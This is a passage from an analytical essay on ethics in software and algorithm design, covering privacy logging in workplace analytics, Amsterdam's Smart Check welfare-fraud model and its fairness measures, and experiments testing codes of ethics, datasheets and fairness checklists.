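All three analytics teams built working logging, but this is weak evidence about EDAP because logging was part of the assignment. A better test is what the teams did about the other problems in their reports.

| Team | Concern in its report | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | Results could be "flawed" or "biased" | Log each chosen analysis | A logged result can still be wrong |
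| Jira | Analyses could be "privacy invasive" | Control access and log each use | Managers still see the ranking |
| Slack | Knowledge about employees conflicts with their privacy | Log each use | Managers still see the network |
| Display | The log could give a false impression of a manager | Guidance for managers, and a way for them to explain their use | The paper describes only the proposals |

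The reports on the analytics tools repeatedly offer logging as the answer, whatever the problem. Logging might discourage a manager from prying, but it does not correct a bias in the analysis. An employee could use the log to find out that a manager has seen a misleading chart and then try to explain it, but the manager may already have formed an opinion by then.

Only the display team seems to have noticed that the log turns managers into data subjects too. If the display coloured some uses red, employees might suspect a manager who had done nothing wrong. The team called this a matter of fairness and wanted managers to be able to explain their reasons, but warned that some might use the explanations to mislead.

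The Slack team recorded the sharpest conflict, between evaluating and knowing about employees and "privacy of workers, freedom of surveillance". The team kept the analysis. As one solution, it wrote that logging keeps employees "at all times informed of the extent of the analysis".

The log does not resolve the conflict that the team had described. The team had raised privacy as a value, written a requirement and built it, but managers could still monitor employees. If privacy means secrecy, managers learn as much with the log as without it. If it means control, employees find out about a use of their data but cannot stop it. If it means information flowing in ways that fit its setting, messages between colleagues still end up in a manager's assessment. The log fully protects privacy only if privacy just means knowing who is looking.

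The team used the log as a reason to find the analysis acceptable. Their decision has some advantages, but these are reasons to add a log to an analysis that is already acceptable. A manager who expects questions may look less often, and an open analysis is better than a secret one. The network could also help the people in it, for example by showing that everyone depends on one overworked colleague.

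Zieglmeier and Pretschner likewise write that logging might enable features that people usually consider invasive, and that it may reduce the need for caution at the outset. They present this largely as an advantage, which it could be when employees want an analysis that a cautious lawyer would have blocked. But it is a disadvantage if developers stop looking for a less invasive design, such as showing the network only to the people in it.

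It is hard to know how much of this is due to EDAP. The students had to build in logging, so they already had their answer when they wrote down the conflict. The paper quotes only fragments of their reports and does not compare one fortnight's version with the next, so readers cannot tell whether the Slack team considered and rejected a gentler design, or whether any report changed a feature. Publishing the full series of reports would show this.

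### Would an ethicist have helped?

In 2020 McLennan and colleagues proposed that development teams permanently include an ethicist. The EDAP researchers object that smaller companies could not afford this and that too few ethicists understand software. They give no figures for either claim, though both are plausible.

They also think that developers have to make these decisions themselves. Gogoll and colleagues cite Google, where a software engineer effectively made the final decision on at least some requests to remove search results, without legal review at the end. Zuber and colleagues add a laboratory experiment in which people who preferred an ethical workplace performed better when they were responsible for it than when someone imposed it on them. The in-house values advocate at CENS found that some engineers were happy to leave the ethics to her.

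The Slack report shows the risk of leaving a team on its own. Someone with training in ethics would probably have spotted the report's weak point, which was not technical. A works council member, or any employee who imagined being in the network, might also have spotted it. EDAP lets a team ask for an ethicist when it cannot agree, but a team that is satisfied with a poor answer has no reason to ask.

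It would be cheaper to have an outsider read each fortnightly report and send back any entry whose answer does not address the conflict beside it. One person could do this for many teams, and the developers would still have to find the solution. The teams were already writing the reports, but nobody in the Munich project tested such a reviewer, so this is only a suggestion.

### Three months under the log

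Zieglmeier and Pretschner then had 15 computer science students use the finished tools for three months. The students formed four small software teams that worked entirely online, and each team chose a leader. The researchers told the leaders to analyse the other members' data and write reports on their performance. The other 11 students were the data subjects and could see in the display how their leaders used the data.

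Nine of the 11 participants found the transparency helpful and ten found it useful, while the rest were neutral. One wrote that it "makes me feel safe". Another wrote that it "makes me even more aware of the monitoring", which made the monitoring impossible to forget. The same student did not trust the log to be correct. One person in 11 is too few to estimate how common this reaction is, but it is reasonable, because a log can alarm someone who had not been thinking about surveillance, even if it reassures someone who had imagined more surveillance than the log shows.

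Ten of the 11 data subjects thought that logging could deter misuse. Of the four leaders, two said that logging had made them look at the data less often, a third thought its effect was slight, and the fourth reported none. One of the first two explained that without logging, he or she would have worried less about having to justify the number of analyses. Even if the leaders did look less often, this was not necessarily a reduction in misuse, because the researchers had told them to run these analyses.

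Asked about work in general, all 15 said they would like access to such a log if their company offered them the choice, and 14 agreed strongly. This result is not very impressive, because once a company has decided to analyse its employees, few of them would turn down the chance to see who is looking at their data. The survey did not ask the harder question of whether they preferred analysis with a log to no analysis at all. The closest question was whether they would prefer inverse transparency to having only the right to accept or reject uses of their data, and 14 of the 15 said they would.

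They risked little by doing so, because their leaders were fellow students who could not dismiss them or refuse them a pay rise. Zieglmeier and Pretschner acknowledge that fear of losing a job can make such a tool useless, that people may stop reading a repetitive log, and that their results are preliminary. They defend using students because a controlled setting keeps out deadlines and office politics, which they say allows them to attribute the results to inverse transparency. But no group used the same analytics without a log, so the study cannot separate the effect of the log from that of a friendly team. It also did not test whether anyone would recognise misuse in the log.

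Zander and Zieglmeier (2023), in *Data Owner Benefit-Driven Design of People Analytics*, tested whether employees would be more willing to share their data if they got something in return, such as automated feedback on their own work. They asked 46 employees in the EU and the UK about a fictitious workplace. More than 70 per cent preferred the version with these benefits, but the benefits did not significantly increase willingness to share data. Some benefits even reduced it, because participants feared negative consequences. The more intrusive an analysis seemed, the fewer people said they would consent to it.

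This study did not test logging, so it does not contradict the students' answers, but it suggests that employees judge the analysis itself, which the Slack team left unchanged. Zander and Zieglmeier also include informed consent among their design principles, under which employees should be able to opt out of an analysis and have their data left out. An employee who objected to the Slack network could then refuse to be in it, which logging does not allow.

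### The pilot at Software AG

The German firm Software AG, which had about 5,000 employees, including some 1,200 developers at 11 sites around the world, also tried inverse transparency. The developers organised their work in iTrac, an in-house system based on Jira that recorded every task and who had dealt with it. *Daten*, by Boes, Hess and colleagues, describes a ten-person "practice laboratory" that began there in August 2020 with support from researchers at three Munich institutes. Pretschner also helped lead this project.

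Software AG already had a works agreement that let managers use iTrac's data to organise development and support but not to judge the performance of teams or individuals. The student leaders in Munich had been told to do what this agreement prohibited. A log can therefore achieve much more at Software AG, where an employee who saw in it that a manager had been counting her completed tasks could point to the rule against doing so. In the student teams, the same entry would have shown only that a leader was following instructions.

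Half of the laboratory studied what employees thought. It invited about 620 people to answer a survey about a hypothetical database that would infer employees' skills from their iTrac records, and 154 replied. The project's report overstates the survey's reach by calling it representative, since about three-quarters of those invited did not take part. Most respondents trusted the company with their data, but about half were sceptical of the database and the rest were inclined to support it. They wanted to know who had retrieved their data, how often and why. A log can automatically record who retrieved the data and how often, but managers would have to give their reasons, much as the students who built the display had proposed.

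The other half of the laboratory worked out four uses for the data:

- a search for colleagues who had solved similar problems
- a way to get in touch with an unfamiliar colleague working on the same task
- an analysis of faults that held up other teams
- a personal report showing employees what managers could learn about them

The members dropped two of the four, partly over data protection. These were apparently the first two, since the members postponed the analysis of faults for lack of time and built the personal report. Judging by the published fragments of their reports, the student teams did not abandon any analysis on ethical grounds. The people at Software AG had reasons to be stricter, since they were designing for their own workplace and the laboratory included a works council member.

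iTrac's personal report lists who has run a database search that returned the employee's name, and what they searched for. Employees can also run searches themselves to see what their manager sees, for example before a feedback meeting. Juliane Harbarth, the developer who explains the tool in the report, says that staff, managers and works council members tried it in two workshops and found it useful.

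The evidence supports the conclusion of Boes and colleagues that inverse transparency is feasible, but not the claim by one of the project's leaders that it works superbly. The laboratory built and tested the tool in a copy of iTrac without live data, so the tests did not involve managers' real searches. Paul Langer, a director who worked on the prototype, regretted that the team had not managed to move it into the live system.

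Jörg Anton, deputy chair of the works council in Darmstadt, liked the idea but wanted a more advanced version that could tell worrying searches from harmless ones, and would use it only in particular cases. Because 1,200 developers search the system all day to find out who is working on what, most entries in an employee's report would presumably come from colleagues doing their jobs.

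## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Unlike the laboratory at Software AG, which tested its tool without live data, the City of Amsterdam ran its system on real welfare applicants, measured whether it treated them fairly, and then abandoned it. The system, Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), gave each application a risk score that determined whether the city should look into it more closely.

Much of what is known about the model comes from a joint investigation that Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published in June 2025. Lighthouse had asked for the code and documents in early 2023 and expected the city to resist for a long time. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city handed over everything at once because it was confident it had built a fair system.

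Data protection law stopped the city from sharing applicants' individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, officials ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. This arrangement eased the value tension between privacy and public scrutiny, but the journalists had to trust the city's totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, though the journalists saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

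### What the model was meant to replace

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, gave the journalists. He said the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

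The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first selection. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing debt, since people who receive too much have to pay back the excess. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

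Amsterdam officials knew how much harm a fraud-detection algorithm could do. The national government had used one to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, faced false accusations. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a Fraud Scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

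For Smart Check, the team chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The finished version left out gender, nationality and age, and the team tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The model sent any application that scored above 0.56 for investigation.

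The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. The first was that it could learn old prejudices from old decisions, as Sennay Ghebreab of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, which the city consulted, pointed out. The city also admitted that staff had labelled past cases partly by subjective judgement. The second problem was that more than half of the applications in the training data counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

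The model had extensive safeguards. The city assessed its effects on data protection and human rights, and the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. A flag did not automatically lead to rejection. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system, describes three further steps, in which one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff were also trained not to trust the model too much.

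### Advice to stop, turned into a list of variables

Caseworkers would use Smart Check, so the applicants it scored were indirect stakeholders. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, represented them and advised the city on welfare. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and met with it twice more.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

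In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent. This roughly fits the city's own figures, in which caseworkers flag 7 applications in 100 and more than half of those are in order, leaving about three.

In the register, the city answered the question of proportionality by arguing that a model that picked applications better than caseworkers would cause fewer needless investigations. The council compared Smart Check with not scoring people at all, while the city compared it with caseworkers who were already choosing whom to investigate. The city's comparison was reasonable, but its argument would hold only if the model picked better than the caseworkers.

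The team responded to the objections by cutting the number of variables and removing age. The research platform concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role", which is true of the list of variables. But the council had not asked for a model with fewer inputs. The team adopted the part of the council's advice that could become a technical requirement and left out the conclusion.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. He told the journalists that there was "too much emotion in that group" and that its members feared another scandal. He may be right, but that does not address the point about the 3 per cent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said, "We distrusted it from the start." The council stopped engaging with the project after six months, just as the team was about to get its first results on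 bias.

### Four ways to count a wrongful flag

The team tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

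The model had no information about nationality or gender, so it must have found patterns in the other inputs that were related to them. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for the city's developers, illustrates this risk with the example of a school that drops nationality from its admissions model but gets the same results, because postcode is closely related to nationality.

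The city also ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which is unusual. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

How unfair a model looks depends on what a team divides the number of wrongful flags by. Suppose groups A and B each submit 1,000 applications, of which 900 are correct in group A and 450 in group B. The model wrongly flags 90 correct applications in each group. It also flags 60 per cent of the faulty ones, which is 60 of 100 in group A and 330 of 550 in group B.

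Each group has 90 wrongful flags, but an applicant who has filled in everything correctly has a 20 per cent risk of being flagged in group B (90 in 450), compared with 10 per cent in group A (90 in 900). The table compares four measures alongside the real figures that Lighthouse Reports gives for Smart Check's first model.

| Measure | Invented group A | Invented group B | First model: Dutch | First model: non-Dutch |
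|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: flagged, out of all applicants | 15% | 42% | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 9% | 9% | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of correct applications | 10% | 20% | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 60% | 21% | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted the harm of undeserved investigations to fall equally on every group. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The handbook also mentions the practical advantage that the false positive share requires only the number of wrongful flags and the size of the group, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were correct.

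The measure handles groups of different sizes well. If group B had sent in only 500 applications, its false positive share would have been 18 per cent, and the city would have noticed the problem. It handles differences in the share of correct applications badly, because

false positive share = false positive rate × share of applications that are correct.

In the real figures, about 53 per cent of the Dutch applications and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch ones were correct. This is why a gap of 29 per cent on the city's measure meant that non-Dutch people with correct applications had a 70 per cent higher risk of being wrongly flagged than Dutch people with correct applications. If the team had brought both groups to a false positive share of 14 per cent, that risk would still have been about 26 per cent for the Dutch group and 35 per cent for the non-Dutch group.

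The city's choice can be defended because a community in which many people face needless investigations suffers from the total number, whatever share of its applications contain mistakes. But an honest applicant has more reason to care about the false positive rate. The difference between the two measures matters more here because the labels were doubtful. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants' applications, the data would have understated how many were correct, and the city's measure would have made the model look fairer than it was.

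One question in the handbook's decision tree for choosing a measure is whether the team trusts its labels. If the answer is no, the tree leads the team away from all the error measures in the table and towards methods that test whether the decision would change if the person's sensitive characteristics were different. Given what the city admitted about its labels, "no" would have been a defensible answer for Smart Check.

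No model can equalise both the false positive share and the false positive rate unless the groups have the same share of correct applications or the model never wrongly flags anyone. But a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. Suppose the invented model still found the same faulty applications but wrongly flagged only 10 people in group A and 5 in group B. The false positive rate would be 1.1 per cent in both groups, and the false discovery rates would be 14 and 1.5 per cent, much closer together than the earlier 60 and 21 per cent. Smart Check's team did not have a more accurate model, so it tried to redistribute the errors.

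### Reweighting the past

The team knew it had to correct the bias or the city would cancel the project. The team used reweighting, which makes some training cases count more and others less.

In another invented example, the training data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. A model trained on these data will learn to flag applicants for any trait associated with being non-Western. To prevent this, the team counts each of the 40 Western cases as 1.25 and each of the 60 non-Western cases as about 0.83, so that both groups have a weighted total of 50. The team does the reverse for applicants who did not deserve investigation, which removes the link between nationality and deserving investigation from the weighted data.

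Smart Check's team adjusted its weights in these directions, which gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, the city's measure of fairness. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at picking applications that deserved scrutiny. De Koning, who joined around this time, said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

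But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. Full-time parents had already faced a higher risk than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. The city did not discover this itself because it left parenthood out of its bias analysis.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who was informally advising the city, raised a broader version of this problem in a letter to officials. He argued that equal treatment by nationality would not guarantee fairness to women with a migration background, and that correcting a bias against these women would not guarantee fairness to those in particular postcodes. Such biases are also hard to detect. Five yes-or-no characteristics divide applicants into 32 groups, and the pilot that followed covered nearly 1,600 applications, or about 50 per group on average.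 A team could miss a serious bias in a group that small, or mistake chance variation for bias.

### The pilot

The pilot ran in 2023, from April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The results went wrong in a direction that nobody had corrected for:

| Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged? | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Pilot |
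|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch people | Non-Dutch people, by 30% | Almost no difference | Dutch people |
| By gender | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| By parenthood | No figure published | Full-time parents | Full-time parents, by more than before | Parents |

The model also flagged more people for investigation, although the city had built it to flag fewer. The journalists found it was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. Lighthouse suspects the threshold of 0.56 was too low. A model trained on data in which half the cases deserved investigation is likely to flag too many people when the real share is far lower. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags but could also have changed which groups were wrongly flagged, so the team would have had to repeat its fairness tests.

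The city's account of the pilot on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, though it gives no figures. It reports that the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The accounts also disagree about how the city ran the pilot, which affects how far readers can trust either verdict. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republication of the joint investigation's main article, describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse's technical account, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, both "better than caseworkers" and "no better than caseworkers" rest on a comparison with an earlier period, when different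 people were applying. Lighthouse's negative verdict is still better supported, because Lighthouse explains its calculations and had totals from the pilot. The verdict is also consistent with the mismatch between the training data and ordinary applications.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the findings on bias, because the 22 per cent gap means little without the number of wrongful flags. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 100 people. A 22 per cent gap would then mean 55 women and 45 men, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. With 400 wrongful flags, the split would be 220 to 180, which would be much less likely to arise by chance.

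Another weakness of the test, which more applications would not have fixed, was that city staff decided which flags were wrongful. If staff judged some groups more harshly than others, the measured bias would be off by an unknown amount, as the training labels were.

### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." Ruling out unintended discrimination with certainty had been a condition for continuing, and the city could not do so. The council agreed with the decision on 17 April 2024.

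The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The real total is uncertain because existing staff did much of the work.

The team would have continued, and De Koning wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model. That was reasonable, since the low threshold at least looked fixable. But another year would have meant more needless investigations of people who were short of money, while the model's benefit was still in doubt.

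The project could be stopped because fairness was a condition for continuing and a politician who was not developing the model judged the result. The students in Munich who used EDAP judged their own tools, and a negative judgement on their form required them to think again rather than stop.

Amsterdam's condition was badly worded, though, because no test can establish with certainty that a model does not discriminate, especially a test on one summer's applications. A more useful condition would have specified in advance how large a gap the city would accept and how many cases it needed to measure that gap. The handbook recommends that each team set such a threshold, and describes an American rule of thumb under which one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. This rule, if applied to wrongful flags, would have failed the first model on nationality (1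 ÷ 1.30 = 0.77) and narrowly passed the pilot on gender (1 ÷ 1.22 = 0.82). Four-fifths may well be too lenient when a wrongful flag sends an investigator to someone's door. But if the city had agreed on a figure beforehand, the team would have known what it had to achieve, and the public would have known what the alderman was deciding.

### Three ways to read the failure

On the most favourable reading, the process worked: Amsterdam looked for bias, found it, and abandoned the system before it could harm many more people. The city deserves some credit for this. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its own welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and it stopped using the model only after journalists had investigated it. A team that ends a project over bias has made an ethical decision, even though it adds no feature.

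But the city stopped the project 20 months after the Participation Council had asked it to, and after a pilot on real applicants. Groot Wassink's explanation was partly political. He said he would have found an algorithm with "enormous bias" very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. In a city with a less attentive council, the same results might have led to the extra 12 months.

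De Zwart is more critical. He thinks the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went on with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea", because nobody can engineer fairness into such a system. Smart Check is weak evidence for such a general claim, because it was one model with questionable labels, an unrepresentative training set and a single round of reweighting. The statistical part of the argument also applies equally to caseworkers, whose mistakes cannot satisfy every measure of fairness either.

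Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, criticizes the decision to stop. The city went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, which Berkers calls "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. One reason may be that officials can avoid responsibility more easily when a computer has made the selection. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, worried that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". That concern justifies caution about the model, but the city should still address bias among its caseworkers, since it now knows which groups they wrongly flag.

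In his better argument, De Zwart questions whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. A person with several old addresses may get a higher score because other people with several addresses made mistakes. This objection does not depend on fairness measures, and it would still apply after reweighting or a perfect result in the pilot.

The record best supports the third reading, that the city committed too early to scoring applicants at all. Its elected council learned about the pilot in the month it was due to start, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that the council was "being informed" and had no real say. She thinks the many protocols hid political questions, such as when profiling is justified, which nobody can "put into a checkbox". The handbook's decision tree has a similar limit, because it starts with which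 kind of fairness the team wants from its model and so applies only once there is a model.

The Participation Council had raised the earlier question, and the city could have answered it in 2022 in a few meetings. The city could have asked how much harm the existing selection did, whether a score was the best way to reduce that harm, and what else the money could buy. IJmker mentions hiring more people for personal contact with residents. De Zwart suggests an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

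His suggestion would also involve scoring people from their personal data, so the council's privacy objection might still apply, but the errors would be much less harmful. The handbook separates punitive models, where people suffer if wrongly selected, from assistive ones, where they suffer if wrongly missed. A person selected by mistake in the benefits search might get an unnecessary letter, and a person it missed would be no worse off than before, although the city would still have to check that the search did not keep missing the same groups.

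### After Smart Check

Bodaar told the journalists in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again: "Niente, zero, nada." He thought it had perhaps been unfortunate to start with one of the most complicated systems. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. The comparison with caseworkers may be the project's most useful result, and the city can act on it without a model, for instance by having a second person check flags before an investigation starts.

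The city was more candid in its decision to end the project than it is in the public record. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but does not explain why the city stopped using it. The entry still lists the advantages that the city expected before the pilot, including that the model treats groups more equally and picks applications better than staff do.

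Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems for ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender. Amnesty International called in June 2026 for a ban on risk profiling by governments, and wants public bodies to stop using it before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026).

Amsterdam's Participation Council, the first body to object to Smart Check, no longer exists. In December 2023, a few weeks after the alderman stopped the pilot, the city's executive proposed withdrawing the ordinance that established it, and the city council agreed (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). There is no sign that Smart Check was the reason.

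## Codes, checklists and data documentation: studies of developers

Amsterdam's team had impact assessments and outside advisers to consult while it built Smart Check. But a single project cannot show whether such help changes decisions, because no second team built the same system without it. A few researchers have made similar comparisons on a small scale by giving some developers an aid, such as a code of ethics or a description of a dataset, and checking whether they decided differently from developers without it.

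### Eleven dilemmas and a code of ethics

The Munich group that developed EDAP argued that codes of ethics are too general to settle a particular case. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which the association had just updated for the first time since 1992.

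The researchers recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a made-up company. About half read a short version of the code, with a link to the full text, and learned that the company's culture was based on it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone considered the same 11 dilemmas and, for each, chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure. The researchers had based seven of the dilemmas on questions developers had posted on a web forum, about topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

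The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among students or professionals.

This is good evidence against a large effect and weaker evidence against a moderate one. On the dilemma about user data, the closest to analytics, 59 per cent of the professionals who had read the code chose the second answer, compared with 46 per cent of those who had not. Among students the figures were 52 and 35 per cent. The gap runs in the same direction in both samples and could be real, whichever answer one prefers. It could also be luck, since with 11 dilemmas there is roughly an even chance that at least one would show a gap this large. The control group had also been told in one line that the company cared about ethics, which may have had some effect of its own, so the study did not compare the detailed code with no appeal to ethics at all.

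In one dilemma, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, participants had to decide whether to write software that evades a test. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would, including 43 per cent of those who had read the code of ethics and 38 per cent of those who had not. Yet 100 of the professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

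Students' answers to this dilemma differed according to whether they mentioned Volkswagen when the researchers later asked about news stories. None of the 19 who mentioned it had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide better if they can connect their own choice to a notorious case. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics. An experiment could test this by telling the story to a random half of the participants.

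All of these answers describe intentions. The researchers had first interviewed people about ethical decisions they had faced at work, but the interviewees could not always remember any and seemed uncomfortable with the subject.

### A datasheet for photographs of faces

A datasheet describes one dataset, including its source, how it was collected and what it is unsuitable for. Developers often use datasets they did not collect, and may know very little about the people in them.

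Boyd's dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), tested whether datasheets help developers notice ethical problems. Boyd gave 23 people who worked in or were learning machine learning a brief from a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to find faces in its security footage, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Participants also received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. By Boyd's estimate, 71 per cent of them showed men and 89 per cent showed white people.

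She gave a datasheet to 11 randomly chosen participants. Everyone then spent about 25 minutes working on a plan while thinking aloud. Afterwards she asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
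| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Of those with a datasheet, 64 per cent raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33 per cent of the others. The difference is large, but the groups are small. If datasheets had no effect, a difference at least this large in favour of the datasheet group would still occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

Boyd's datasheet also identified some of the problems for participants. It stated that the data came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in the pictures had not necessarily consented. Datasheets are partly meant to give such warnings, but their authors can only warn about problems they know of. The experiment therefore tested a good datasheet, and a careless one might help much less.

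Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Another participant, who had already called face detection "scary", joked about skipping the questions on confidentiality, but after reading that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs, said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." The datasheet could also reassure readers. One participant took its existence as a sign that people had probably discussed the concerns already, but then read it more critically than anyone else.

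Asking developers about ethical issues takes much less effort than a datasheet and worked about as well. All 12 people without a datasheet named an ethical issue by the end of the interview, three of them after indirect questions and five only after Boyd asked directly. She suggests asking developers such questions at irregular intervals, because they could get into the habit of answering "no" to a question on every form. She asked each person only once, so her study does not show how long a question keeps working.

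### What they did after noticing

Most participants wanted to change the mix of faces in the training data, but they disagreed about the right mix. Some wanted equal numbers from every group. Others wanted the photographs to match the population of the United States or the shops' customers, and one wanted them to match the criminal population. Two said the mix should give similar accuracy for each group. These choices would produce different systems. For example, a model trained on photographs that match the customers of a shop in a mostly white suburb could still have a much higher error rate for the shop's few Black customers than for its white customers.

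The proposed methods also differed. Several people would have collected more photographs or given more weight to existing pictures of minorities. Two considered darkening the photographs of white people. One dropped the idea after realising that faces differ in more than skin colour, and the other looked for software to do it.

Privacy fared worse, since many participants raised it but only two suggested doing anything about it. Rebalancing the data cannot fix a lack of consent, and collecting more photographs of faces makes the problem larger. Four participants, all with datasheets, considered replacing the photographs altogether, and one without a datasheet considered stopping the project.

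Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so many people were thinking about bias in policing. A less topical problem, such as the subtraction in the invented team dashboard, would probably have been harder to notice with or without a datasheet.

She later used value sensitive design to develop a searchable guide that helps engineers match an ethical problem to a technical remedy. The guide addresses the difficulty her participants had after they noticed a problem, but feedback from engineers and researchers mainly improved its usability.

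### The squeaky wheel and the red button

A developer who learns something troubling from a datasheet still has to decide whether to mention it, and a checklist can make mentioning it part of the job. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The researchers began with interviews, then showed practitioners a draft in two rounds of workshops and revised it after each round.

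The practitioners described fairness work that depended on luck and on a few committed people. Colleagues spotted a problem because they happened to sit near each other. There was no agreed time to raise problems, so anyone who raised one risked being, as one practitioner put it, "this annoying squeaky wheel". Some feared for their careers. One asked how a company could give everybody the "big red button" from software security, so they could halt a release without becoming known as troublemakers.

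The best argument for a checklist is that an unfinished item gives a developer grounds for a delay that do not depend on personal convictions. Teams at one company used to release products despite accessibility problems, but began to hold such products back after the company introduced formal checks. Similarly, nurses in operating theatres felt freer to raise safety concerns after hospitals adopted checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen.

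Checklists also work as reminders. The published *AI Fairness Checklist*, by Madaio, Stark and colleagues, includes the point that people belong to several groups at once, and that looking at each group separately may hide harm to people in more than one. Hans de Zwart had to make this argument to Amsterdam in a letter, whereas a team that had it on a checklist could have started looking for such harm before the pilot.

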